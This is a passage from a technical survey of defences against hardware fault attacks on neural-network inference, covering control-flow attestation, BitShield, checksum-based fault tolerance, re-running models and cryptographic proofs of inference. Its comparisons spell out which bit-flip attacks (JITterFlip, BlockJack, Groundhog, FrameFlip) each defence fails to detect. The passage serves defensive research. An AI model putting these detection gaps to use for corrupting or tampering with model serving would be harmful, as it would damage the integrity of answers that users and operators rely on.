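| Verify and start a device's software | 51.9 million cycles | Not tested | 0.001% more than basic CFI |

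The secure bootloader in the last row is the most realistic example. It spends nearly all its time verifying a digital signature, and only the final comparison and the branches that follow need protection. Its code grew by 2.4%. A program that consists mostly of comparisons would slow down far more, as the first two rows show.

The method detects up to five flipped bits in a single number. In simulations with flips spread over the whole calculation, it reliably detected up to three. With four flips, the attacker reversed the result in 0.0002% of cases.

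This protection also depends on the numbers being correct when the program encodes them. If a fault changes the count of failed attempts before the program multiplies it by the constant, the comparison produces a valid result for the wrong count. The program then takes the branch that matches this result, and every state check passes.

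## How far does control-flow integrity carry over to neural networks?

Control-flow integrity and attestation can protect the programs that run a neural network, but they do little to verify the network's answer, because a typical network follows nearly the same path for every input and its behaviour depends on the weights. Path checks can still detect an attacker who makes the processor run the wrong code. The first system to trace a model's CPU and GPU code together slowed image models by a factor of 2 to 120 in tests, and it was not designed to stop hardware faults.

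### One path for every input

A program that checks a password runs different blocks of code for correct and wrong passwords, so a record of its path shows whether it accepted the password. The path through a dense neural network doesn't reveal its output, because the network uses all its weights for every input. An image classifier multiplies the same matrices in the same order whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. Even ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, rarely needs a branch, because a processor can pick the larger of two numbers with a single instruction.

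A damaged weight doesn't change the program's execution path. A neuron with two inputs performs two multiplications and one addition, even if a bit flip changes one of its weights from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38. The original and corrupted networks would therefore produce identical path records.

This regularity makes the path unusually easy to check. C-FLAT, the attestation system for small devices, has to handle programs with huge numbers of permitted paths. A dense network with a fixed input size has close to one permitted path, and a verifier can know in advance how often each loop should run. That could help detect faults like the one that made a microcontroller apply only the first of 32 filters. A check on individual jumps would miss this fault because leaving a loop is a permitted jump, but a report that counted repetitions would show one instead of the expected 32.

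The execution path varies somewhat with the amount of data, but not with its meaning. A longer text needs more repetitions of some loops, and a server may use different GPU kernels for small and large batches of requests.

### When the data choose the path

Some models do choose their path based on the input. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's scores determine which experts process a token. If each layer picks two of eight experts, there are 28 possible pairs per layer, so over 32 layers a token could take 28^32 paths, or about 2 × 10^46. The control-flow graph permits all of them, so a verifier can't use it to detect that a damaged router, as in the Groundhog attack, has picked the wrong experts. Some servers also run all the chosen experts with one GPU kernel that receives the experts' indices as data, so the path is much the same whichever experts run.

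A network with early exits can give its answer after an intermediate layer. *Aegis* (2023) uses these exits to defend against bit flips, because damaged weights in later layers don't affect an input that exits early. It also varies which exits are available so that an attacker can't predict which layers will matter, but this prevents a verifier from predicting the exit too. Against one earlier attack, the defence increased the number of flips needed for a similar success rate 35-fold.

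Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. If the small model proposes four tokens, the pass produces at least four when the large model accepts them all, but only one when it rejects the first. The number of passes therefore depends on how often the two models agree, and a verifier who sees only the control-flow path can't tell how often they should agree.

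Just-in-time compilation creates a different problem. The server generates some of its code while running, so a control-flow graph prepared in advance doesn't cover that code. This affects ordinary servers because vLLM now uses PyTorch's just-in-time compiler by default, as Wang and colleagues note in the JITterFlip paper.

### Tracing the CPU and GPU together

Most attestation systems record only what the CPU does. The CPU treats a GPU kernel as data to send to another device, so the CPU's execution path doesn't show which kernel ran or what it did. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, July 2026), a paper written mostly by Nvidia employees, describes a system that records what both the CPU and the GPU do. Its example is a robot whose host processor picks an image model to suit the surroundings, runs the model on the GPU and steers by the result. A separate safety monitor checks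 the record and can stop the robot.

The researchers consider attackers who exploit a software bug, for example by feeding malicious data to the robot's sensors. GPU kernels can have the same kinds of memory bugs as ordinary programs. Each GPU thread stores the address to return to after a function call, and earlier researchers had shown that an attacker could overwrite that address with oversized input.

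Lindenmeier and colleagues divide the attacks into five classes:

| Class | What the attacker does | What should reveal it | Did they test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hijacks the path of the host program | A jump that isn't in the CPU graph | No |
| B | Hijacks the path of a GPU kernel | A jump that isn't in that kernel's graph | Yes, with one attack |
| C | Alters a kernel's code before it reaches the GPU | An unknown hash | No |
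| D | Launches a different but genuine kernel | A hash that isn't authorised at that point in the program | No |
| E | Changes the number or grouping of threads | A configuration that isn't authorised there | No |

Class E needs no change to any code. If a kernel uses 1,024 threads to process one row of data each, launching it with 512 threads leaves half the rows unprocessed, even though every thread that runs follows a permitted path.

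Recording the path of every GPU thread would produce far too much data, because a kernel can have thousands of them. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all the active threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore has one thread record the path for all of them. Suppose a branch depends on whether a number is negative, and it is negative for 20 of the 32 threads. The GPU runs those 20 threads and the other 12 separately, and one thread in each group writes a record, which makes two records instead of 32. Each record takes 16 bytes and identifies the block of code, the warp and the threads that were active.

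WarpGuard then ties each GPU record to the host program. It intercepts each call that launches a kernel and hashes the kernel's code. It also records the launch configuration, the call's location in the host program, and a counter that identifies the launch. The verifier looks up that location in a list of policies, which specify the kernels and configurations allowed there. It then uses the counter to find the matching GPU records and checks every jump in them against the kernel's graph. The CPU graph, the kernel graphs and the policies together form one graph of the whole program.

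This ties a launch to particular code but not to particular weights. If the robot's indoor and outdoor models share an architecture, they may use the same kernels in the same configuration and differ only in their weights. An attacker who swapped one set of weights for the other would then pass every check. The policies also apply only to launches that happen, so they would not by themselves reveal that a fault had suppressed one.

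The prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash function that isn't designed to resist deliberate collisions. The paper describes the hash as covering the position and operation code of each instruction, but elsewhere claims that it covers every byte. If it covers only positions and operation codes, changing a constant in an instruction wouldn't change the hash.

### Tests on a robot computer

The prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, whose CPU and GPU share 8 gigabytes of memory. It used existing tools that insert recording code into compiled programs, so it also works with closed-source libraries. It collected the CPU records but didn't verify them, and someone had to compare the launches with the policies by hand.

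In the one attack that Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced, malicious input made a GPU kernel return to the wrong function, which added 10 to a number instead of 1. That function was part of the kernel's code, so checking only whether each block belonged to the kernel would have missed the attack. The verifier caught it because the graph contained no jump from the end of the first function to the start of the second. To make the tracing tool include the second function, the researchers had to add a call to it that never runs.

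They also measured the overhead on eight image models running on Nvidia's TensorRT software. Recording every block of code slowed the models by factors ranging from 15.5 for the classifier ResNet-50 to 120 for the object detector YOLOv3-Tiny. The 120-fold slowdown is about as bad as the delays that JITterFlip caused. It left YOLOv3-Tiny running at 0.22 inferences per second, which is too slow for a moving robot that has to avoid obstacles. A model that sharpens images was almost as slow. It produced 3.2 million records per kernel launch, or about 51 megabytes, compared with at most 42,000 for the six faster models.

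Recording only the start of each function reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times. ResNet-50 then completed 82.1 inferences per second, up from 20.5 with full recording. Lindenmeier and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that a hijacked program will most likely jump between functions. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who overwrites return addresses, but less so for a bit flip, which can change a branch inside a function.

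On a set of general GPU benchmarks, full recording slowed programs by 39.3 times on average, and function-level recording by 26.7 times. Programs ran almost as slowly when the inserted recording code did nothing, so most of the overhead came from the tools that insert it. On CPUs, built-in tracing hardware can reduce the overhead to less than 5%, but Nvidia GPUs have no publicly available equivalent. The researchers considered sending the verifier a single hash of the path, as C-FLAT does, but rejected this because computing the hash took too much GPU time and the verifier couldn't have located an error within a long run.

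### Why WarpGuard doesn't cover most faults

Lindenmeier and colleagues assume that the hardware, the operating system, the GPU driver and Nvidia's other GPU software are sound. They don't claim to detect an attacker who changes which way a conditional branch goes, and they exclude attacks that change only data.

Flipping a weight changes data. The paper says data-only attacks inside the GPU have not yet been shown to be practical. This may be true of attacks that exploit software bugs, but GPUHammer had already used bit flips in GPU memory to ruin image classifiers in 2025.

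JITterFlip falls under two of the exclusions. It reverses a branch, so the program still takes a permitted path, and the servers it targets generate GPU kernels at run time. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave code generated at run time to future work.

WarpGuard's records are not fully secure even against the software attacks it was built for. They can be stored in memory that the monitored kernel can write to, so an attacker who hijacks the kernel could erase them before the host collects them. Collecting them more often gives the attacker less time to do this but doesn't prevent it.

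### Checking a GPU kernel before it runs

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) addresses the narrower problem of how to confirm that a GPU is about to run the right code when an attacker may control the host's operating system. It does this on an Nvidia A100 without special security hardware on the GPU.

The verifier runs in an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that the operating system can't read or change. It sends the GPU a function that computes a checksum of its own code, along with an unpredictable number that affects the result. The function keeps the whole GPU busy, so adding instructions to fake the checksum should slow it down. If the correct checksum arrives in time, the verifier accepts the function as genuine. The function then computes a SHA-256 hash of the user's kernel for the verifier to check, and starts the kernel directly so that no other program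 can take its place.

The timing has to be very precise. The best version took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the verifier's limit was 0.4964 seconds. Adding one instruction that did nothing raised the minimum time to 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit.

But that version lacked self-modifying code, which SAGE needs to detect an attacker who runs an altered copy from another part of memory. With this code, the function used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, which left room for an attacker's instructions. A further change restored full use of the GPU, but the verifier then took 39 minutes to compute the expected checksum on the Intel processor. None of the tested versions was both secure against altered copies and practical to verify.

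Once the check is complete, the user's kernel runs at its normal speed, but the user has to repeat the check before running another kernel. In one test, the check took 757 million clock cycles, compared with 215 million for the matrix multiplication that followed. A language model launches many kernels to produce one token, so checking before each one would be impractical. Ivanov and colleagues list support for software such as TensorFlow, which divides its work between the CPU and GPU, as an unsolved problem.

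SAGE corresponds to class C in WarpGuard's list. It would detect a bit in the kernel's code that flipped before the hash was computed, but not one that flipped afterwards. Ivanov and colleagues also trust the GPU's hardware and driver, and exclude physical attacks on the chip. None of the fault attacks on models described so far changed the code of a GPU kernel, so SAGE would not have stopped them.

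### Checking the code and the answer together

If a model is compiled into its own program, any check on its code normally becomes part of that program. An attacker who can flip bits in the model's code can then flip bits in the check too. Chen and colleagues pointed this out in their study of compiled models, and the same six researchers later built BitShield, a defence designed to protect itself.

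Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *BITSHIELD*, start from the idea that an attack matters only if it changes how the model reaches its answer. For each input, BitShield compares the model's probabilities with an even guess across all the classes. It then works out how much a small change to each weight in the last layer would affect the difference between them, and adds up the sizes of these effects. For an ordinary last layer, ignoring any biases, the total is

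total = (sum of |y_i − 1/n|) × (sum of |h_j|)

where y_i is the probability of class i, n is the number of classes and h_j is one of the layer's inputs.

Suppose there are two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the last layer's inputs are 2 and 3. The total is (0.4 + 0.4) × (2 + 3) = 4. BitShield sets its limits from the training data. If the totals there ranged from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, it would extend each end of the range by 30% of its distance from the average. The limits would be 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.1 and 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.5, so a total of 4 would pass.

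If a flipped bit in the weights raised the inputs to 200 and 300 and made the model completely certain, the total would be 1 × 500 = 500. If a fault in the code left all the inputs at zero, the total would be zero. Both totals would trigger an alarm. A wrong answer with ordinary confidence and ordinary inputs could still pass.

BitShield also links this calculation to a checksum of the program's code. It stores some of the numbers it needs XORed with the correct checksum, and recovers them by XORing them with a checksum that it computes as the model runs. Suppose one number is 3 (0011 in binary) and the correct checksum is 0101. The program stores 0110, and the same checksum turns this back into 0011. If a flipped bit in the code changes the checksum to 1101, the program gets 1011 (11 in decimal) instead of 3, and the total will probably fall outside the limits. BitShield therefore doesn't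 need a separate yes-or-no comparison of the checksums, which a fault could reverse.

The program also compares the checksum directly before each layer and crashes if it is wrong. This stops many attacks early, and an attacker who got past the comparison would still face the scrambled numbers. An ordinary comparison is still needed to check the total against the limits, and Chen and colleagues leave that step to the user.

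The BitShield paper tested its defence on ten image classifiers compiled for ordinary processors. The tests simulated Rowhammer with five levels of memory susceptibility and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model and the defence. An attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points without causing a crash or an alarm.

| | Without BitShield | With BitShield |
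|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on code | 100% | 0% |
| Successful attacks on weights | 96.2% | 7.5% |
| Average accuracy after a successful attack on weights | 11.0% | 54.1% |

BitShield's perfect result against attacks on code is partly due to a shortage of usable bits. In 2,346 of the 5,000 attempts, the attacker found no usable bit, either because the memory had no suitable cell or because every useful flip would have set off an alarm. In another 143, accuracy fell too little for the attack to count. BitShield detected all of the remaining 2,511. The attackers were trying to lower accuracy, so the tests don't measure how well BitShield would detect a backdoor.

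Inference took 2.47% longer on average, and the method raised no false alarms on ordinary test images at the standard setting. The overhead was highest, at 8.22%, for a model with 1,000 classes, because its last layer was larger. A language model that chooses from 150,000 tokens has 150 times as many outputs. Chen and colleagues expect their method to extend to any network that can be trained, but tested only classifiers.

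Wang and colleagues explain that BitShield does not cover JITterFlip because BitShield protects the program that a compiler makes from a model. JITterFlip attacks the serving software around the model, and FrameFlip attacks a shared library, also outside that program. BitShield's principles might work for serving software after a substantial redesign. Even then, BitShield's total would not reveal JITterFlip's slowdowns, since it would still be 4 in the example above.

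The defence by Yan and colleagues is also meant to cover code, including shared libraries. It inserts random dummy operations during inference, which would make it awkward to combine with attestation, because the program's path would vary between runs in ways a verifier couldn't predict.

### Which check covers which fault?

For faults like JITterFlip's, Wang and colleagues recommend checking the outcomes of important branches or the integrity of the stored code. The host code they analysed contains more than 36,000 conditional branches, so checking every outcome would take a lot of work.

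Bookkeeping checks have so far covered only block tables. In the BlockJack paper, Wang and colleagues mention that servers keep similar records of which cached text they can reuse and where they have moved it, but leave the security of those records to future work.

The table compares published fault types with four kinds of check. "Out of scope" means the check doesn't examine the part that the fault changes. "Untested" means the researchers published no result for that combination. No check covers more than a few of the faults, and most positive results come from simulations.

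| Fault | MAC on weights | Hash of code | CFI or attestation | Validation of bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped weight | Detects it, in simulation | Out of scope | Excluded by WarpGuard | Out of scope |
| Flipped weight in a router (Groundhog) | Untested | Out of scope | Excluded by WarpGuard | Out of scope |
| Flipped value in the KV cache | Only if it also covers the cache, as SILK does | Out of scope | Excluded by WarpGuard | Out of scope |
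| Flipped code in a compiled model | Out of scope | BitShield stopped all simulated attacks, but a fault can bypass a plain checksum | Untested | Out of scope |
| Flipped branch in a shared library (FrameFlip) | Out of scope | Misses it if it checks only the file; untested in memory | Excluded by WarpGuard | Out of scope |
| Flipped branch in serving software (JITterFlip) | Out of scope | Recommended but untested | Excluded by WarpGuard | Out of scope |
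| Changed block number (BlockJack) | Out of scope | Out of scope | Excluded by WarpGuard | Patches rejected every tested change |
| Instruction skipped by a glitch | Out of scope | Misses it, because the stored code is unchanged | Some designs detect it, but untested on neural networks | Out of scope |

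## Can the computation itself be verified?

The computation can be verified, but methods that need little computing check it only partly, and a full proof takes more than 40 times as much computing as the inference it covers. An operator can check the arithmetic during inference, run the model again on another machine, produce a cryptographic proof of the answer, or use hardware that attests to the software it loaded.

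| Method | What it can show | Extra cost | Does it notice a brief fault in one inference? | Does it check the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums on the arithmetic | Each matrix product matches its inputs | About 12% in one implementation | Yes, if the error is large enough | Only with sums stored in advance |
| Running the model again | The answer fits the model, allowing for rounding | Up to one more inference per answer checked | Only if the fault clearly changes the answer | Yes, against the verifier's copy |
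| Cryptographic proof | The answer follows from particular weights | 41 to 94 times normal inference | Yes, if the proof covers the affected step | Yes, against a published fingerprint |
| Confidential computing | Genuine hardware loaded the expected software | Often small | No | Only if the loaded software does so |

### Sums that must agree

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Suppose the rows of A hold the inputs for two tokens and B holds a layer's weights:

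A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The column sums of C must equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. In symbols, eᵀC = eᵀ(AB) = (eᵀA)B, where e is a column of ones. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, so the columns of C must add up to 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. If a bit flip changes 43 to 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the check fails.

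The same check works for rows. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of C must add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. After the flip, the second row adds up to 97. The error is where the wrong row and the wrong column meet, and subtracting 4 from that entry repairs it. This technique, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, dates from 1984, as Khosla notes in *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026).

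The check can also detect changes to the weights if the server calculates their row sums before the change occurs. Suppose a bit flip changes the weight 5 (0101 in binary) to 13 (1101). C becomes [[27, 22], [67, 50]], and its first column adds up to 94. A server that calculates the expected total from the damaged weights also gets 4 × 13 + 6 × 7 = 94, so the check passes. But if the server stored the row sums 11 and 15 while the weights were still correct, it expects the rows of C to add up to 41 and 93. They add up to 49 and 117, so the check fails.

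### A random test for errors that cancel

Fixed sums miss some combinations of errors. If faults turn C into [[20, 21], [42, 51]], every row and column still has the right total. Freivalds' test, from 1977, can catch such errors by multiplying the rows by random numbers before adding them up. With the random numbers 1 and 3, the combined row of A is (1 + 9, 2 + 12) = (10, 14), and multiplying it by B gives (148, 172). The same combination of the altered C's rows gives (146, 174), and the mismatch reveals the error.

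These errors cancel only if the two random numbers are equal, which happens one time in ten if the server picks digits from 0 to 9. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on delegating inference to an untrusted server, gives the general rule that, for exact arithmetic in a finite number system, a wrong product passes with probability at most one divided by the number of possible random values.

Even if each random number is only 0 or 1, the test catches a wrong product at least half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes a short proof. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry. With all the random numbers fixed except the one for that entry's row, changing that one from 0 to 1 changes the result by exactly that entry, so at most one of the two choices can give zero. Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of a miss to at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. An attacker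 must not know the random numbers in advance, or they could choose errors that cancel. Accidental faults aren't chosen to cancel, so fixed sums are usually enough to catch them.

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns by the standard method takes n³ multiplications, while Freivalds' test takes about 3n². For n = 4,096, that is 69 billion against 50 million, so the test adds about 0.07%. The overhead is higher in practice because GPUs are built for large matrix products and are less efficient at the thin ones the test uses. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the test on three kinds of chip and found that its relative overhead fell as the matrices grew, but was higher in bfloat16, where special circuits speed up the main multiplication more than the test.

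The saving disappears when a server generates one token for one user, because multiplying a matrix by a single vector takes only n² multiplications. The server can avoid this problem by storing the row sums of B, since the weights don't change. Computing the expected total for each token then takes only n more multiplications.

### Why rounding forces a tolerance

In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions affects the result. For example, bfloat16 keeps eight significant bits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because rounding removes each 1 in turn, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The two sides of a checksum add numbers in different orders, so they often disagree slightly even on a GPU that is working correctly. The server therefore has to accept small differences, which means it can miss real errors that are just as small.

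The classical tolerance is Ku, where K is the number of products in each sum and u measures the format's rounding error. The formula is valid only if Ku is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Khosla gives Ku as about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point and about 32 in bfloat16, so the formula doesn't apply to bfloat16, which many language models use.

Khosla therefore set the tolerance by measurement. After 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on one Nvidia T4, the chosen threshold should give about one false alarm per million multiplications. The next step was to flip bits in the results:

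| Bits flipped in the result | Detected |
|---|---|
| One exponent bit | 304 of 400 |
| The sign bit | 155 of 200 |
| One or more of the lowest three fraction bits | 0 of 600 |

The 76% for exponent bits fell short of the 90% target that Khosla registered before collecting data. Flipping one of the lowest fraction bits changes a number by about 3% at most, which a network would often tolerate. An earlier version of the detector, which combined all the rows into a single total, caught no sign flips. The analysis code also had an easily made mistake: when an error was so large that the checksum was no longer a finite number, comparing it with the threshold gave "no error".

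These tests changed only the results, not the weights or the sums inside the multiplication. Evidence from real hardware is less encouraging. Khosla cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues of 15 production machines with silent data corruption. Checksums failed to flag the errors on 14 of them, apparently because the errors were small enough to pass as rounding error. The study used 32-bit numbers, for which the classical tolerance is valid.

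Integer arithmetic avoids rounding error. If a quantized model multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products as 32-bit integers without overflow, the two sides of the checksum must match exactly.

Other work has tried to reduce the overhead or check more of the model. *V-ABFT* (2026), which estimates rounding error from the spread of the numbers, added 11.98% to running time on average on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) argues that full checking has high overhead because it needs extra memory reads, which are already the bottleneck in language-model inference. It found that checking selected operations prevented most of the accuracy loss with a fraction of the overhead. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a circuit that covers a whole attention layer with one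 checksum, including the step that turns scores into proportions. The circuit increased chip area by 5.3% and energy use by less than 1.9%, but operators can't add it to existing GPUs.

A simpler check uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be. The vectors (3, 4) and (1, 0) have lengths 5 and 1, so their dot product can't exceed 5. The check would catch a fault that changed the correct result, 3, to 1,000, but would miss one that changed it to 4. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) tested this approach but found checksums preferable for the routers in mixture-of-experts models.

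Arithmetic checks can detect an error before the answer leaves the server, but they cover only the multiplications that run, and they don't verify that the inputs are the right ones. In the BlockJack attack, the GPU multiplied another user's keys and values correctly, so an arithmetic check would have passed. A fault that stops the host from launching a GPU kernel would also stop any check built into that kernel.

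### Running the model again

A second machine can repeat the inference and compare the answers, as long as it doesn't share the damaged part. The checking model in the FrameFlip tests did share it.

Comparing answers is difficult because healthy GPUs often produce different ones for the same prompt. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that the order of additions depends partly on how many requests the GPU is processing together, so a busy server and a quiet one can calculate slightly different token scores for the same prompt. Different GPUs and software versions also divide the work differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts for one user's token can depend on other users' requests, because each expert has limited capacity. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then diverges.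 The paper cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, despite always choosing the highest-scoring token.

Engineers can write GPU kernels that keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. Two runs on the same type of GPU with the same software then match exactly, so any difference indicates an error. Thinking Machines Lab's kernels reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. A verifier with different hardware or software still has to allow for rounding differences.

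The verifier already has the complete answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel instead of generating them one at a time as the original server did. This often gives it three to five times the throughput.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a fingerprint that tolerates rounding differences. The server takes the largest values from one of the model's internal layers and encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial. For example, if the only two values were a 5 at position 2 and a 9 at position 4, the polynomial would be 2x + 1. The verifier recomputes the layer and compares its largest values with the polynomial's values at the same positions. The answer passes if enough of the floating-point exponents match and the fractions differ only slightly.

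According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single set of thresholds fails to detect small changes such as quantization. This kind of fingerprint also can't show that the model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could produce the text some other way, run it through the model and submit the resulting fingerprint.

Token-DiFR checks the choice of each token. Servers commonly pick a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. A verifier who knows the random seed can reproduce the noise exactly. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.02 for "cat", 5.01 for "dog" and 1.30 for "fish". If the server chose "dog", the gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 3.72 for "fish" would be very suspicious. In experiments with Token-DiFR, more than 98% of the server's tokens matched the verifier's exactly.

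Token-DiFR could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. That means a random sample from the altered model scored as more suspicious than a random honest sample over 99.9% of the time. Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed internal values, reached the same AUC with only two tokens. It sends 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints, but doesn't check how the server chose its tokens. Small deviations were harder to detect when the honest servers used two types of GPU, because the normal differences between those servers were larger.

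These rates apply to changes that affect every token, such as quantization or a wrong setting. Karvonen and colleagues combine scores from many tokens because a single token usually carries too little information. They did not test hardware faults. Averaging could easily hide a fault that slightly affects one token, but a flipped weight that damages every answer should stand out. Rerunning the original prompt should in principle also expose a BlockJack answer based on someone else's text, but it would miss JITterFlip's slowdowns, which left the tokens unchanged.

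The verifier must have a trusted copy of the weights, so the method is practical for open models and for a provider checking its own servers, but not for customers of a company that keeps its weights secret.

### Proving an answer to someone without the weights

A cryptographic proof removes the need for that copy. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed model gives this output for this prompt. If the proof also keeps the weights secret, cryptographers call it zero-knowledge.

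Several of these systems use sumcheck, a method for verifying a very large sum using checks at a few random points. Suppose the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy add up to 11 over the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 5x + 3. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, for which the formula gives 23. The prover sends g(4, y) = 7y + 8. Trying y = 0 and y = 1 gives 8 + 15 = 23.
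3. The verifier picks a random y, say 2, for which this formula gives 22. The verifier then calculates g(4, 2) directly and also gets 22.

A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a different formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so at a random x the prover's next claim is almost certainly false too, and the check in the last step fails. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the method needs only 30 rounds. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the method also works for neural networks. In practice, the prover replaces the random choices with hashes of its earlier messages, so it doesn't need to exchange messages with a verifier.

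Such proofs require exact arithmetic, so their designers replace the floating-point model with an integer version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion. Numbers that differ by a multiple of the prime become indistinguishable, just as 3 and 10 have the same remainder when divided by 7. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, about a quarter of the prime, so the design has to guarantee that no quantity grows large enough to be mistaken for another.

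The largest model in these studies is Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with about 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion process each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced the system that proves it, FlashProve, in November. This table compares it with Sable and with zkLLM, an earlier system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured:

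| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221 to 226 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s |

Sable and FlashProve each need only one GPU, but producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. For FlashProve, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The provider also needs about 39 minutes to create a commitment, which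 then covers about 16 million requests. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that each FlashProve request can have at most 1,024 tokens, whereas Sable has proved sequences of 16,384.

The two systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, FlashProve's default setting proves only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. A fault that changed an earlier token would go unnoticed, because the proof does not check how that text was generated. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. FlashProve does keep the weights secret. Repeated Sable proofs would reveal them after about 20,000 uses, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

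Sable would be very unlikely to miss a fault in a step it covers. A wrong product makes one of the equations false, and a false claim has about a 2^−103 chance of surviving any one round. FlashProve's designers also proved their protocol sound in the proof assistant Lean. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, and nobody has formally verified the prover.

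However, a proof can fail even when nothing went wrong, because the integer version of the model used for the proof doesn't always give the same output as the floating-point original. Solberg found that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the bfloat16 model at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider who answers customers with the floating-point model will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. The provider can avoid this by serving the integer version. The loss of quality may be small, since Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

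### Checking only a sample

Proofs take much less time to produce if they cover only randomly chosen parts of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a server that commits to all of the model's intermediate values and then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to the layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

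Sampling works well against a provider who secretly uses a cheaper model, because every part of the computation is wrong and almost any sample reveals it. A hardware fault may affect only one layer, and a proof that covers 10 of a model's 80 layers, chosen at random, has a 12.5% chance of including that layer.

Song's system checks samples of the real floating-point computation, with a tolerance for rounding, so the provider doesn't need an integer version. By default, it guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation is bad. Each sample then has at most an even chance of missing the problem, so the chance that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2^−105. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes more than six times as many samples for the same guarantee, and a single wrong multiplication would still be far below that threshold.

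A proof, whether complete or sampled, can't show that the committed weights were the right ones. If a bit flipped before the provider made the commitment, every later proof could be valid for the damaged model. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from a public copy of the weights and notice the difference. If the weights are secret, customers have to trust that the provider committed to the right ones.

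### What confidential hardware signs

Confidential computing relies on trust in the chip maker rather than on a mathematical proof. The processor runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Nvidia has extended this protection to its data-centre GPUs. Running a program this way adds much less overhead than producing a proof. *πCreds* (2026) reports that the overhead comes mainly from moving data between the CPU and GPU, and that many language-model workloads slow down very little.

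A remote user checks the set-up through attestation. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes two signed reports, one from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass.

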